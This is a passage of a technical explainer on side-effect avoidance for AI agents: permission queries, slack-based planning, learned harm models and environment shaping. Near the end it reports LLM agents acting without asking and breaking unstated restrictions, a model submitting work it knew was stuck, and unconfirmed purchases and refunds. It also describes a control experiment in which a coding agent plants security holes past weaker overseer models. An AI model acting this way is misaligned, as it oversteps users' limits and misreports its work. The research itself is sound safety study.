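| Carpet, box 1 | Box 2 | −9 | Box 2 |
| Carpet, door 2 | None exists | – | None |
| Carpet, box 1, box 2 | Long way | −12 | None |

The final list has four features and therefore 16 subsets, and the algorithm skips 11 of them. Box 3 and door 3 never get onto the list, so the robot doesn't need to ask about them. Door 1 is not on the list either, because it is already open.

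The algorithm finds every dominating policy. Suppose the user locks some features that are on the final list and some that are not. The algorithm has already found the best policy for the case where only the first group is locked. That policy changes nothing outside the list, so it is still the best when the second group is locked too.

In the worst case, the computing time grows exponentially with the number of relevant features, but the actual time depends heavily on the layout. If $n$ carpets offer $n$ alternative routes, each slower than the last, the algorithm solves only $n+1$ programs. In another of the paper's layouts, it must solve a program for half of all the subsets.

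A designer could use the same method to choose questions about where the robot may stop to replan. The model would need a stop-to-plan action that takes a realistic amount of time and, for each kind of place, a yes-or-no feature that records whether the robot has stopped there. If no dominating policy stops in a doorway, the robot doesn't need to ask about doorways.

### One question to improve a safe route

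Once the user has approved opening door 2, the robot can take the long way, but the carpet, box 1 and box 2 are still worth asking about. In the 2018 paper, the agent may ask the user only one question, about at most $k$ features, and the user says which of them it is free to change.

The value of a question depends on the answer. If the agent asks about the features $\Phi_q$ and the features that are really free are $\Phi_c$, its post-response utility is the value of the best policy it may then follow:

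$$u(\Phi_q, \Phi_c) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\Phi_? \setminus (\Phi_q \cap \Phi_c)}} V^\pi$$

The agent may change only the features that it asked about and that the user said were free. Everything else in $\Phi_?$ stays locked, even if the user would not have minded.

Zhang and colleagues compare questions by regret, meaning how much more the agent could have gained by asking something else. The pairwise maximum regret of asking $\Phi_q$ instead of $\Phi_{q'}$ is the largest such loss over everything the user might think:

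$$\text{PMR}(\Phi_q, \Phi_{q'}) = \max_{\Phi_c \subseteq \Phi_?} \big[\, u(\Phi_{q'}, \Phi_c) - u(\Phi_q, \Phi_c) \,\big]$$

The maximum regret of $\Phi_q$ is the largest value of this quantity over all alternative questions $\Phi_{q'}$. The minimax-regret query is the question whose maximum regret is smallest. If the robot in the room may ask about one feature, the calculation is as follows.

| Question | Reward if free | Reward if locked | Worst case | Maximum regret |
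|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | −5 | −12 | Carpet locked, box 1 free | −8 − (−12) = 4 |
| Box 1 | −8 | −12 | Box 1 locked, carpet free | −5 − (−12) = 7 |
| Box 2 | −9 | −12 | Box 2 locked, carpet free | −5 − (−12) = 7 |

The robot should therefore ask about the carpet. The carpet is also the feature on the fastest route, so a greedy agent would ask about it too.

A greedy method can choose a poor question when a route needs several approvals. Slides by Zhang and colleagues show a case with $k = 2$ in which the greedy method's question has a maximum regret of 10, while the best question's is 1. The following rewards produce the same figures: 0 for crossing carpets A and B, −1 for crossing A and walking around B, −10 for crossing only carpet C, and −20 for avoiding all three.

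With the greedy method, the robot chooses its question from the best route and asks about A and B. If A is locked and C is free, the robot gets −20, but asking about C would have given it −10. If the robot asks about A and C instead, its maximum regret is 1, which occurs when B is also free and the robot walks around it unnecessarily. Asking about B and C has a maximum regret of 20, because permission to cross B is useless without permission to cross A.

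Minimax regret doesn't need an estimate of what the user will say, which is useful in a new building, but it also doesn't use one when it is available. If the carpet in the room has a 5% chance of being free and box 1 has a 90% chance, the minimax rule still chooses to ask about the carpet, even though that gains 0.05 × 7 = 0.35 on average and asking about the box gains 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.

### Skipping most of the possible questions

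With ten relevant features, there are 210 possible questions about four of them. Zhang and colleagues prove two theorems that let their algorithm, MMRQ-k, find the minimax-regret query without evaluating every question. Both theorems use the adversarial policy, which is the policy responsible for a question's maximum regret.

One theorem limits the features the algorithm has to consider. The algorithm starts with a single question and keeps a pool of features, adding the features that each adversarial policy changes. If every question it can form from the pool has an adversarial policy that changes only features in the pool, the best of these questions is also the best of all possible questions.

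The other theorem lets the algorithm rule out individual questions. Suppose the algorithm has evaluated a question about box 1, and the adversarial policy crosses the carpet. Any other question that leaves out the carpet must have at least as much regret as the first, because the same policy gives it that much regret too.

In the room example, these theorems let the algorithm evaluate two questions instead of three. It first evaluates the question about box 1 and adds the carpet to the pool. It then evaluates the question about the carpet, whose adversarial policy moves box 1. Box 1 is already in the pool, so the search ends without evaluating the question about box 2.

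Zhang and colleagues tested MMRQ-k on a 6 × 6 grid in which a robot moves north, east or northeast to a switch in the far corner. In each of 1,500 trials, they placed ten carpets at random but kept the left column and top row clear so that the robot always had a safe route. Steps onto a carpet carried no penalty and other steps carried a random penalty of up to 1, so permission to cross carpets could reduce the robot's total penalty. They scored each question by its maximum regret, scaled so that the best possible question scored 0 and a useless one scored 1.

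MMRQ-k always found a question as good as the one from an exhaustive search, and it was much faster as $k$ grew. The greedy method was even faster and did about as well for small $k$, but it did worse for larger values, with the widest gap when the robot could ask about four out of ten relevant features. When the robot could ask about nearly all of them, even random questions did well.

MMRQ-k minimises the same quantity used as the score, so it was almost certain to do best. A fairer test gave each feature a probability of being free and measured average regret. MMRQ-k still did better than the greedy method unless the probabilities were extreme. If users nearly always refused, no question helped much, and if they nearly always agreed, the greedy method benefited from its optimism.

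### Asking when no safe route is known

If the user has approved no changes to the room, the robot has no safe route to improve on. Zhang and colleagues studied this case in 2020. Their robot starts with a probability $p_F$ that each feature is free, then asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe policy or shows that none exists. It tries to ask as few questions as possible on average.

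To show that no safe policy exists, the robot has to find a locked feature on every dominating policy's route. To show that one does exist, it could seek approval for everything on a single route, but that gives little guidance on where to start. Zhang and colleagues instead adapt the irreducible infeasible set, an idea from work on linear programs that have no solution. Here it is a set of unknown features that blocks every route if all of them are locked, but leaves some route open if any one of them is free.

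In the room, the only such set is the carpet and door 2. The robot can cross the carpet if it is free or go the long way if door 2 is free, but it is stuck if both are locked. The boxes matter for finding a faster route but not a safe one, so the robot needs to ask at most two questions.

The two possible endings correspond to two conditions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{a safe policy exists} &\iff \text{every irreducible infeasible set contains a feature known to be free} \\
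\text{no safe policy exists} &\iff \text{every route changes a feature known to be locked}
\end{aligned}
$$

Both are set-cover problems, in which one choice can cover several sets and the aim is to cover them all with few choices. The robot's problem is harder than the textbook version because the robot can only choose which feature to ask about, and the user's answer determines which of the two problems that feature helps to solve.

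In the paper's example, a robot can reach a switch by two routes. The upper route changes features 1 and 2, and the lower route changes features 1 and 3. The irreducible infeasible sets are {1} and {2, 3}. Feature 1 is free with probability 0.5, and each of the others is free with probability 0.6.

The best order begins with feature 1. If it is locked, both routes are blocked and the robot stops after one question. If it is free, the robot asks about feature 2, and it needs to ask about feature 3 only if feature 2 is locked. The average number of questions is

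$$1 + 0.5 \times (1 + 0.4) = 1.7$$

A plausible alternative is to pick the route most likely to be safe and ask about the feature on it that is most likely to be free. Each route has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so this "most likely policy" rule starts with feature 2 or 3. Say it asks about feature 2. If that is free, the answer for feature 1 settles the matter, for a total of two questions. If feature 2 is locked, the robot turns to feature 3. It stops there if feature 3 is locked too, and otherwise needs a third question about feature 1. The average is

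$$0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times (0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 3) = 0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 2.6 = 2.24$$

Feature 1 is the better one to ask about first because a "no" rules out both routes, and a "yes" eliminates one of the two infeasible sets.

### Choosing the next question

The set-cover heuristic turns this reasoning into a score. Let $I$ be the infeasible sets that still lack a free feature and $R$ the routes that still lack a locked one, and let $I[\phi]$ and $R[\phi]$ be the ones that contain feature $\phi$. The robot asks about the feature with the highest value of

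$$h_{SC}(\phi) = p_F(\phi)\,\frac{|I[\phi]|}{|I|} + \big(1 - p_F(\phi)\big)\,\frac{|R[\phi]|}{|R|}$$

In the example, feature 1 scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75, and each of the others scores 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5. After each answer, the robot updates both collections and rescores the remaining features.

Choosing one question at a time is close to optimal if the robot knows whether a safe policy exists, because a feature's expected contribution to either problem never grows as answers come in. The robot doesn't know this, and choosing by score can work poorly when one outcome is much more likely. Suppose features 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 of being safe to change. Feature 1 scores 0.55 and the others score 0.5, so the robot asks about feature 1 first. But a safe policy probably doesn't exist, and the quickest way to show this is usually to find that features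 2 and 3 are locked. Starting with feature 2 takes 2.09 questions on average, compared with 2.71 when starting with feature 1.

Zhang and colleagues' other heuristic, the inverse coverage ratio, accounts for this by estimating how many questions remain:

$$\text{ICR} = \frac{P(\text{safe policy exists})\,|I|}{\max_\phi p_F(\phi)\,|I[\phi]|} + \frac{P(\text{none exists})\,|R|}{\max_\phi \big(1-p_F(\phi)\big)\,|R[\phi]|}$$

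Each fraction is the number of sets left divided by the number that the best next question is expected to deal with, weighted by the chance that the search ends that way. The robot asks the question that gives the lowest expected ICR. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the expected ICR is 1.21 if it asks about feature 2 and 3.33 if it asks about feature 1, so it asks about feature 2, which is the better choice.

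The paper's shortcut for computing infeasible sets can miss some of them. It accepts only sets that share exactly one feature with every route, which is stricter than the paper's own definition. The correct sets share at least one feature with every route and would stop doing so if any feature were removed. If three routes change features {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, any two of the features form an irreducible infeasible set, but no set passes the shortcut's test. An implementation that used the shortcut would then have no sets left to cover and would report a safe policy before asking the user anything. The error would show up when the linear program had no solution.

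In the experiments, the robot again had to reach a switch on a 6 × 6 grid, this time with five random walls and 10 to 14 carpets. Zhang and colleagues ran 200 trials for each setting and randomly drew each carpet's probability of being free. Both heuristics came close to the smallest possible average number of questions and did better than simpler rules, including "most likely policy". The inverse coverage ratio came slightly closer but took a little more computation.

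With 14 carpets, exactly finding the best order took about 41 seconds per question. Each carpet can be free, locked or unknown, so if all 14 are relevant, the exact method has to consider 3¹⁴ (about 4.8 million) combinations.

Zhang and colleagues also varied how willing the user was to give permission. Some simpler rules did well when most carpets were likely to be free, and others when most were likely to be locked, but only the two heuristics stayed close to the optimum across the whole range. The same pattern appeared on a 10 × 10 grid with 40 carpets, where the program had five seconds to find as many routes and infeasible sets as it could.

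These experiments measure the number of questions but not the quality of the resulting policy. In the room, a robot that first asks about door 2 and hears "yes" stops asking and takes the long way, although the carpet might have been free as well. If the user will accept another question, Zhang and colleagues suggest continuing with the 2018 method, which would ask about the carpet here.

### Wrong answers, linked features and unclear questions

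Both papers assume that the user's answers are correct. A mistaken "no" delays the robot or leads it to give up on a task it could have done safely, but a mistaken "yes" removes the guarantee, because the linear program treats that feature as free from then on. The risk grows with the number of approvals a route needs. If 5% of approvals are mistakes, the carpet route, which needs one approval, has a 5% chance of relying on a mistaken one. The route past box 1 also needs approval for door 2, so its chance is about 10%. A designer could therefore prefer routes that need fewer approvals, but neither paper does so.

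The methods also assume that the user's answers about different features are independent. The robot therefore often asks more questions than it needs to, since someone who protects one pale carpet will probably protect another. If features 2 and 3 in the example always had the same answer, the average number of questions would fall from 1.7 to 1.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest treating all boxes as one feature if the designer knows that the same rule applies to all of them.

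The robot can also act unsafely when whether the user accepts a change to one feature depends on another feature. Zhang and colleagues mention a user who doesn't mind open interior doors as long as the exterior doors stay closed. If the robot asks about each door separately, the user may agree to leave each one open, picturing the other one closed. The robot may then leave both open and let the cat out. To prevent this, it would have to ask about leaving both open at once.

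The user also has to understand what each feature means. "May I change door 2?" could mean opening it for a moment or leaving it open all night. Zhang and colleagues partly address this by letting the robot ask whether a door is "revertible", meaning that the robot may change it but must restore it before the end. In their tests with such features, the robot using the greedy method spent both parts of its question on door 2, asking whether it was locked and whether it was revertible. With MMRQ-k, the robot asked about door 2 and the carpet, because closing the door takes only one extra step, so permission to leave it open is worth little.

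Zhang and colleagues' robot would wait for an answer to the question it had chosen, but real users may not answer. The robot in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) allows for this when it learns about side effects. It groups similar states and samples more often from groups in which it has already found side effects. It then chooses the form of question that it expects to be most informative, given the effort of answering and the chance of getting no reply.

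### Whether agents learn to ask

Zhang and colleagues' agent asks the user because it is programmed to. Agents built on language models have to recognise for themselves that they lack information, and recent studies show that they often continue without asking.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to the problem of side effects. It starts with 48 computer tasks that have complete instructions, then removes or blurs the goal, the context or the restrictions. The paper tests five models, each with four harnesses, the software that manages a model's context and tools. When the instructions left out the goal, the agents asked for clarification in 31.8% of runs. When the instructions left out restrictions, such as a ban on opening secret files, the agents asked in only 4.9%. They completed 77.5% of these tasks but kept to the unstated restrictions in 4.7% of runs, and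 no run both completed the task and kept to the restrictions.

The low compliance rate is unsurprising, since an agent cannot obey a rule that nobody has told it. The low rate of asking is more worrying because it suggests that these agents treat whatever the user has not mentioned as permitted, while Zhang and colleagues' agent treats it as locked. How often agents asked depended heavily on the harness. Averaged over all the incomplete instructions, they asked in 26.6% of runs with one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three.

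In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), agents could ask for the missing part of a task and would receive the full instructions if they asked a suitable question. In 62 episodes in a simulated science environment, the model GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded with the full instructions but failed with the altered ones. It never asked in 59 of these failures. In some of them, the missing part was the rule for sorting an object into a box, and the agent chose the wrong box.

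Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, hid three to five necessary details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Four leading models from early 2026 solved 75–89% of the tasks with full information, but only 4–24% when they had to decide when to ask. The models could discover many of the gaps only while working on the task. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the hidden details when it could explore the database and 11% when it saw only the instructions. The same model sometimes noted that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

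Training can improve how models ask for clarification. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a model with 32 billion parameters for useful questions and penalised irrelevant or repeated ones. It asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa. A trained agent described in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and complete instructions, it correctly judged whether to ask in about 84% of cases.

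Other training has failed to produce the habit of asking. *Small agents should know what their tools do* tested office assistants on requests that gave only a contact's first name when two contacts shared it. The instructions told the assistants to ask when information was missing, and a lucky guess counted as a failure. The original model and all nine trained versions scored 0%. One of the trained versions invited the wrong person to 22 of 45 meetings. Adding examples of bad guesses to the training of some versions did not help. The paper concludes that a model needs good examples of each kind of question it should ask.

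Asking for confirmation did not carry over reliably either. One version had learned to confirm before deleting or sending anything in the office, but made 24 unconfirmed purchases, cancellations or refunds in 547 tasks in an online shop, compared with seven for the untrained model. All the models in this study had at most four billion parameters, so the results may not hold for larger ones. But the failures in *AM-Bench* show that larger models have a similar problem, at least when the missing information is a restriction.

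A planner that computes which questions to ask avoids this problem, but only for features someone has listed. A language-model agent usually has no such list. The tool declarations in the office study could provide one, because each tool declares which resources it reads and which it changes. A harness could treat every undeclared or unapproved change as locked and block the tool call until the user answered, so the agent would have to ask even if it had never learned when to.

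## What to do when no approved route reaches the goal

If the user locks both the carpet and door 2, the robot cannot reach the switch without breaking a rule. It can leave the switch on and report the problem. Alternatively, the user can accept limited harm, or someone can change the room so the harm cannot happen.

### Stopping and reporting

Zhang and colleagues' agent stops once it has shown that no safe policy exists, so the user learns about the conflict before any damage and can reconsider. The agent's report is more useful if it lists the locked features that together block every route. In the room example, the user would then know that unlocking either the carpet or door 2 is enough to allow a safe route.

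Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that this rule is unsuitable when the user expects the agent to finish its task with as little harm as possible. For example, a car that stays parked because every road has puddles fails a user who needs to get to work.

An agent with a strict permission list also needs somewhere safe to wait. If a robot finds its last approved route blocked halfway across a street, it needs an approved way back, and the planner has to check for one before the robot leaves the pavement.

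### Accepting some harm within a slack

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, give the agent two objectives in a fixed order. It first works out the lowest expected cost of its task. It then looks for the policy with the least harmful side effects among those that cost at most a set amount more. That amount is the slack, $\delta$. If costs replace rewards, the problem is

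$$\min_\pi \; V_N^{\pi}(s_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_1^{\pi}(s_0) - V_1^{*}(s_0) \le \delta$$

where $V_1^\pi$ is the expected cost of the task under policy $\pi$, $V_1^*$ is the lowest possible cost, and $V_N^\pi$ is the expected total penalty for side effects. In an example from Saisubramanian (2021), in *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, the best cost is 10 and the slack is 5, so the agent may choose any policy that costs between 10 and 15.

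Keeping the objectives separate gives the user a firm limit on how much worse the agent will do its job. If they were combined in a single weighted sum, the designer would have to find by trial and error how to weigh minutes of delay against the price of cleaning a rug.

The numbers in this example come from a driving problem in the 2020 paper. Crossing a cell costs 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. Driving fast through a puddle has a penalty of 5, or 10 if pedestrians are nearby. Suppose a route has ten cells, four of them with puddles, and two of the puddles have pedestrians nearby.

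| Slack | Where the car slows down | Cost of the trip | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nowhere | 10 | 30 |
| 1 | One puddle with pedestrians | 11 | 20 |
| 2 | Both puddles with pedestrians | 12 | 10 |
| 3 | Both of those and one other puddle | 13 | 5 |
| 4 or more | All four puddles | 14 | 0 |

To find the smallest slack that avoids all side effects, the program solves the problem, deletes every action that causes a side effect and solves it again. The slack is the difference between the two costs, which here is 14 − 10 = 4. If no solution remains after the deletions, side effects are unavoidable and the user has to choose a slack.

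The procedure does not weigh each increase in slack against the penalty it removes. In the table, the first two units of slack remove 20 points of penalty and the next two remove only 10, so some users would stop at 2. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022), an extended version of the work, suggests showing the user several solutions with different slacks.

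The pavement robot could use the same method, with a penalty for each slide into the street. On its longer walk, where getting back after a slide costs 5, going slowly on one of the ten stretches adds 0.7 to the expected cost and prevents 0.06 slides on average. A slack of 2.1 therefore allows three slow stretches, which lower the average from 1 slide per trip to 0.82.

### How the slack gets lost

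To compute a policy, the 2022 method converts the total slack into an allowance for each state. The agent may take an action only if it costs at most

$$\eta = (1-\gamma)\,\delta$$

more than the best action there, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If the agent loses at most $\eta$ on every step, its total discounted loss is at most $\eta/(1-\gamma) = \delta$, so it always stays within the slack.

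This rule keeps the task within the slack but can leave nearly all of the slack unused. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and a slack of 4, the car has an allowance of 0.2 in each state. Slowing down adds 1 to the cost of driving fast, so the car may not slow down at any puddle. It could do so only if the user granted a slack of 20, even though avoiding every splash adds only 4 to the total cost.

Srivastava and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a robot that pushes a box over a rug. The robot can wrap the box in a protective sheet for a cost of 5, and the user allows a slack of exactly 5. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the slack in each state is only 0.05, so the robot never wraps the box, even if it has a perfect model of the harm. With their method, which applies the slack to the whole plan, the robot wraps the box and keeps the rug clean.

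### Why the task-first order does not suit safety-critical harm

In the driving example with a slack of 3, the car splashes through one puddle however large the penalties are. Raising a penalty changes which puddle the car slows down for, but it doesn't give the car more slack. That may be acceptable for muddy water. But if each puddle were a place where the car might hit somebody, no sensible user would accept a method that takes that risk to save one unit of travel time.

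Saisubramanian and colleagues say that the objectives may have to be reordered when the harm is safety-critical. If the planner minimizes harm first and cost second, the car slows down at all four puddles without any slack. But if every route causes harm, the car still takes the least harmful one unless the model includes staying at home. A designer who reverses the order should therefore add an action for abandoning the task.

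The method also assumes that the agent starts without information about the harm and learns about it from a person's reactions or its own mistakes. A self-driving car should not be allowed to learn to avoid collisions this way in traffic.

### Learning the penalty from feedback

The 2022 paper compares several ways of teaching the agent what the side effects are.

| Feedback | How it works | Main weakness |
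|---|---|---|
| Random queries | A person gives the exact penalty for randomly chosen pairs of a state and an action | People can rarely give exact figures |
| Strict approval | A person rejects every sampled action that causes harm | The agent cannot tell mild harm from severe harm |
| Lenient approval | A person rejects only actions that cause severe harm | The agent never learns about mild harm |
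| Corrections | A person watches the agent, stops it before a harmful action and names a better one | Someone has to watch all the time |
| Demonstrations | A person performs the task, and the agent treats its own differing actions as harmful | The agent learns nothing about states that the person did not visit |
| Exploration | The agent tries random actions 10%, 50% or 90% of the time and receives penalties | It is risky outside a simulator |

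Approval, corrections and demonstrations don't supply numbers, so the agent gives every action it considers unacceptable the same fixed penalty. A statistical model then predicts penalties for situations the feedback didn't cover.

Corrections and demonstrations can also lead the agent to rule out acceptable actions. After a correction, it assumes that every action except the one the person named is unacceptable in that state.

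Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the methods on five box-pushing and five driving problems, all on 15 × 15 grids. When the agent could avoid harm altogether, corrections needed the fewest samples. Random queries and strict approval greatly reduced the penalty after 500 samples. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, though adding more did not always help. Exploration worked within a reasonable number of episodes, probably because the agent mostly explored near its usual route, where it most needed the information.

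The researchers tested unavoidable harm only in box-pushing, with a slack of 15% of the expected cost. Strict approval did worse here. It identifies harmful actions, which is enough when harm can be avoided, but it doesn't show which harm is smaller. For example, if a car has to splash through one of two puddles, a person using strict approval rejects both, and the car has no reason to prefer the one without pedestrians.

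All the methods did badly when the agent's description of the world lacked the relevant features. For example, a robot that doesn't record the type of floor gets feedback that pushing the box is sometimes acceptable and sometimes not, but it can't tell the cases apart.

### Limiting harm over a whole run

The slack method adds up a penalty for each action, so it cannot represent harms that depend on the whole run, such as the stain a robot leaves when it crosses the carpet with wet wheels. Srivastava and colleagues handle these cases with a finite-state controller, a small machine that processes the run step by step and stores only the information relevant to the side effect, such as whether the wheels are wet.

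| Current node | Robot crosses | Next node |
|---|---|---|
| Dry wheels | Carpet | Dry wheels |
| Dry wheels | Puddle | Wet wheels |
| Wet wheels | Puddle | Wet wheels |
| Wet wheels | Carpet | Stain |
| Stain | Either | Stain |

When the run ends, the controller outputs a category such as "mild" if it is in the stain node and "no side effect" otherwise. A program uses expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables, to learn the transitions from past runs that a person has sorted into categories. The designer must supply the features that the controller reads, such as whether the robot is in a puddle, but doesn't write the rules.

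The planner then treats each combination of a node and a state as one state. With the three nodes above, the problem becomes three times as large, but the harm no longer depends on anything outside the current state. The planner can therefore use a constrained MDP, which it solves with the same kind of linear program that keeps an agent out of unapproved states. The program has two additional limits:

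$$y(c) \le \alpha_c \quad \text{for every category } c, \qquad V^* - V^\pi \le \zeta$$

Here $y(c)$ is the expected discounted number of times that category $c$ occurs, $\alpha_c$ is the most the user will tolerate, and $\zeta$ is the slack. $V$ is a reward, so the loss is $V^* - V^\pi$. The agent can use all the slack in one place if that is where it helps.

Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on box-pushing and driving. A box-pushing run had a mild side effect if the robot dirtied up to 25% of the rug and a severe one if it dirtied more. An eight-node controller trained on 75 labelled runs classified 91% of new runs correctly. For driving, it took 300 training runs to reach 89% accuracy with a seven-node controller.

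With a tolerance of zero and a slack of 20% or 25%, the agent caused no side effects in either problem. With a slack of 15%, the driving agent still caused none, but the planner found no solution for box-pushing. Under the task-first method with an allowance in each state (the lexicographic method), the box-pushing agent caused side effects in about 97% of runs, whatever the slack.

The planner's limits apply to the harm the controller predicts. A controller that misclassifies one run in ten may classify some harmful runs as harmless, and a planner searching for efficient, harmless runs is likely to find them. The designer should have a person label some runs of the finished policy and retrain the controller if it made mistakes. Discounting also makes any limit above zero less strict, because the controller outputs the category only at the end of the run.

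### Learning patterns with a neural network

A finite-state controller suits a problem with a limited number of states. Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023), in *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, use a recurrent neural network, which reads a run in order and can handle continuous quantities such as temperature. For each run $\tau$, the network estimates the probability $\hat{C}_i(\tau)$ that the run belongs to harm category $i$. The agent then maximises its reward while keeping the average of this estimate below a tolerated share $d_i$:

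$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \max_\theta \; J_R(\pi_\theta) - \sum_i \lambda_i \big( \mathbb{E}[\hat{C}_i(\tau)] - d_i \big)$$

$J_R$ is the expected reward, $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, and $\lambda_i$ is the weight of the penalty. During training, $\lambda_i$ rises while the agent causes more harm than the limit allows and falls otherwise, so nobody has to choose the weight in advance.

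It is hard to work out which actions caused the harm. A simple version of the method scores the whole run and makes every action in a bad run less likely, including the harmless ones. The better version also uses the model of the environment to calculate how a small change to each action would alter the network's estimate, so it can correct only the actions that affect that estimate.

Low and colleagues first compared both versions with the lexicographic method on harms tied to single actions. The table shows average results, with penalties of 5 for mild side effects and 10 for severe ones.

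| Method | Box-pushing reward | Box-pushing penalty | Driving reward | Driving penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic method | −30.43 | 0.76 | −26.59 | 8.24 |
| Scoring the whole run | −28.29 | 59.00 | −28.10 | 5.10 |
| Correcting individual actions | −26.80 | 0.30 | −25.78 | 2.97 |

The results varied a great deal between problems, so the difference between 0.76 and 0.30 means little. The contrast with Srivastava and colleagues is more interesting, because the lexicographic method hardly worked in their tests. The layouts probably explain much of this. A small allowance in each state is enough when a harmless detour adds almost no cost, but not when the agent has to take one high-cost action, such as wrapping the box.

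Two further tests involved harm that built up over time. In one, the agent had to cross an area with a dirty zone, and spending more than one time step in the zone caused a side effect. In the other, the agent controlled the heating of several rooms, including a server room that could not be warmer than 21°C for two time steps in a row. Both tests aimed for 95% of runs to have no side effect. An agent trained only for reward caused harm in nearly every run. The version that corrects individual actions almost always met the target in the dirty-zone problem, and most of its training runs led to a safe policy for the heating. The simpler version failed both tests.

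The network needed close to 200,000 labelled runs for each of these problems, compared with 75 or 300 for the finite-state controllers. A simulator can label that many if the designer can write down the rule, but then the agent hardly needs to learn it. If a person has to judge each run, only the controllers are realistic.

### Adjusting the caution while the agent works

Low and colleagues fix the penalty's weight when training ends, so it may be wrong if the agent later meets new conditions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (May 2026) describes a method that keeps adjusting the weight while the agent works.

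In each state $s$, the agent has a score $U(s,a)$ for each available action and a cautious fallback action $a_0$, such as doing nothing. Several overseers, which may be smaller AI models or simple safety checks, also score the actions. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for an action and for the fallback, an idea that comes from attainable utility preservation. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

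$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t \sum_i \big| q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0) \big|$$

where $q_i$ is the score from overseer $i$. After each action, the program observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

The target $\alpha$ is the rate of violations that the user will accept, and $\eta$ here sets the size of the adjustments. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.3$, a violation with a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.285 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions cancel out one violation, so the rate settles at one in twenty.

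The paper proves that after $t+1$ actions, the average loss is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting weight and $\bar\lambda$ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the fallback. If $\bar\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda_0 = 0$, the bound for the settings above is about 9.3% after 100 actions and 6.4% after 300. It holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an opponent has chosen.

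The proof assumes that the fallback is always available and never causes a loss, and that at least one overseer scores every other action differently from the fallback. The program must also observe each loss correctly and immediately. Random errors in the observations or a limited delay weaken the bound only slightly. But if nobody notices a violation, the weight goes down when it should go up.

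One test used 300 software bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of programming problems. A coding agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes for each bug. The most thorough fix had a 50% chance of containing a security hole that the agent was told to plant. Ten overseers running the weaker model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the fixes without knowing what to look for. The fallback was the quickest fix, which never contained a planted hole.

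| Rule | Fixes with a planted hole | Bugs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets but lost much of the stronger agent's ability. At the 5% target, the share of bugs it solved was only 2.3 percentage points higher than with the fallback alone.

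The results were better for the user in a text adventure game with ethical choices. With a target of 15%, the violation rate fell from 21.5% to 12.7% and the agent's reward stayed about the same. With a target of 5%, the rate after 100 steps was 6.2%, still slightly above the target because the extra term in the bound had not yet shrunk enough.

The game had no do-nothing action, so the fallback was the action with the fewest violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond that minimum. This is one way to apply the method when every route causes some harm, though the guarantee then covers only avoidable harm. For example, a robot that has to dirty either the carpet or a cheap mat would have zero loss if it dirtied the mat.

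The guarantee applies to a long-run rate, and according to the paper, the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes. The weight rises only after a violation, which is too late if the first one is fatal. For a robot near traffic, the fallback should again be to head for the ramp, because standing still could cause harm when the weight is highest.

### Changing the surroundings

If the whole floor is carpet, no amount of learning will let the robot cross it without touching carpet. A person could put down a protective sheet. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, describe how to choose such changes. Their agent knows nothing about the side effects and only plans its task. A designer, usually the user, judges the harm and changes the surroundings:

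1. The agent plans its task and shows the designer some sample runs.
2. The designer estimates the harm from these runs and stops if it is tolerable.
3. Otherwise, the designer picks the change with the greatest benefit and updates the map that both of them use.
4. The agent plans again. If it can no longer do its task within the slack, the designer rejects the change.
5. They repeat this until the harm is tolerable, no change is worth its cost or they have tried every change.

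The benefit of a change is the reduction in the penalty minus the cost of making the change. Suppose a rug covers six cells, and the robot pushes its box over three of them at a penalty of 5 each, for a total of 15. In the 2022 experiments, a protective sheet cost 0.2 per cell and removing the rug cost 0.4 per cell. Either change eliminates the penalty, so the sheet has a benefit of 15 − 1.2 = 13.8 and removal has a benefit of 15 − 2.4 = 12.6. The designer therefore chooses the sheet.

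Covering the rug with a sheet also leaves the robot's plan unchanged, because the robot's model doesn't include the rug. Nobody has to test a new plan, and the sheet works whatever route the robot takes. Moving the rug to another part of the room is less reliable, because the robot may later have a reason to go there.

The procedure never increases the harm to the user, provided that the designer has judged the agent's policy correctly from the sample runs. The available changes may not be enough to reduce the harm to a tolerable level.

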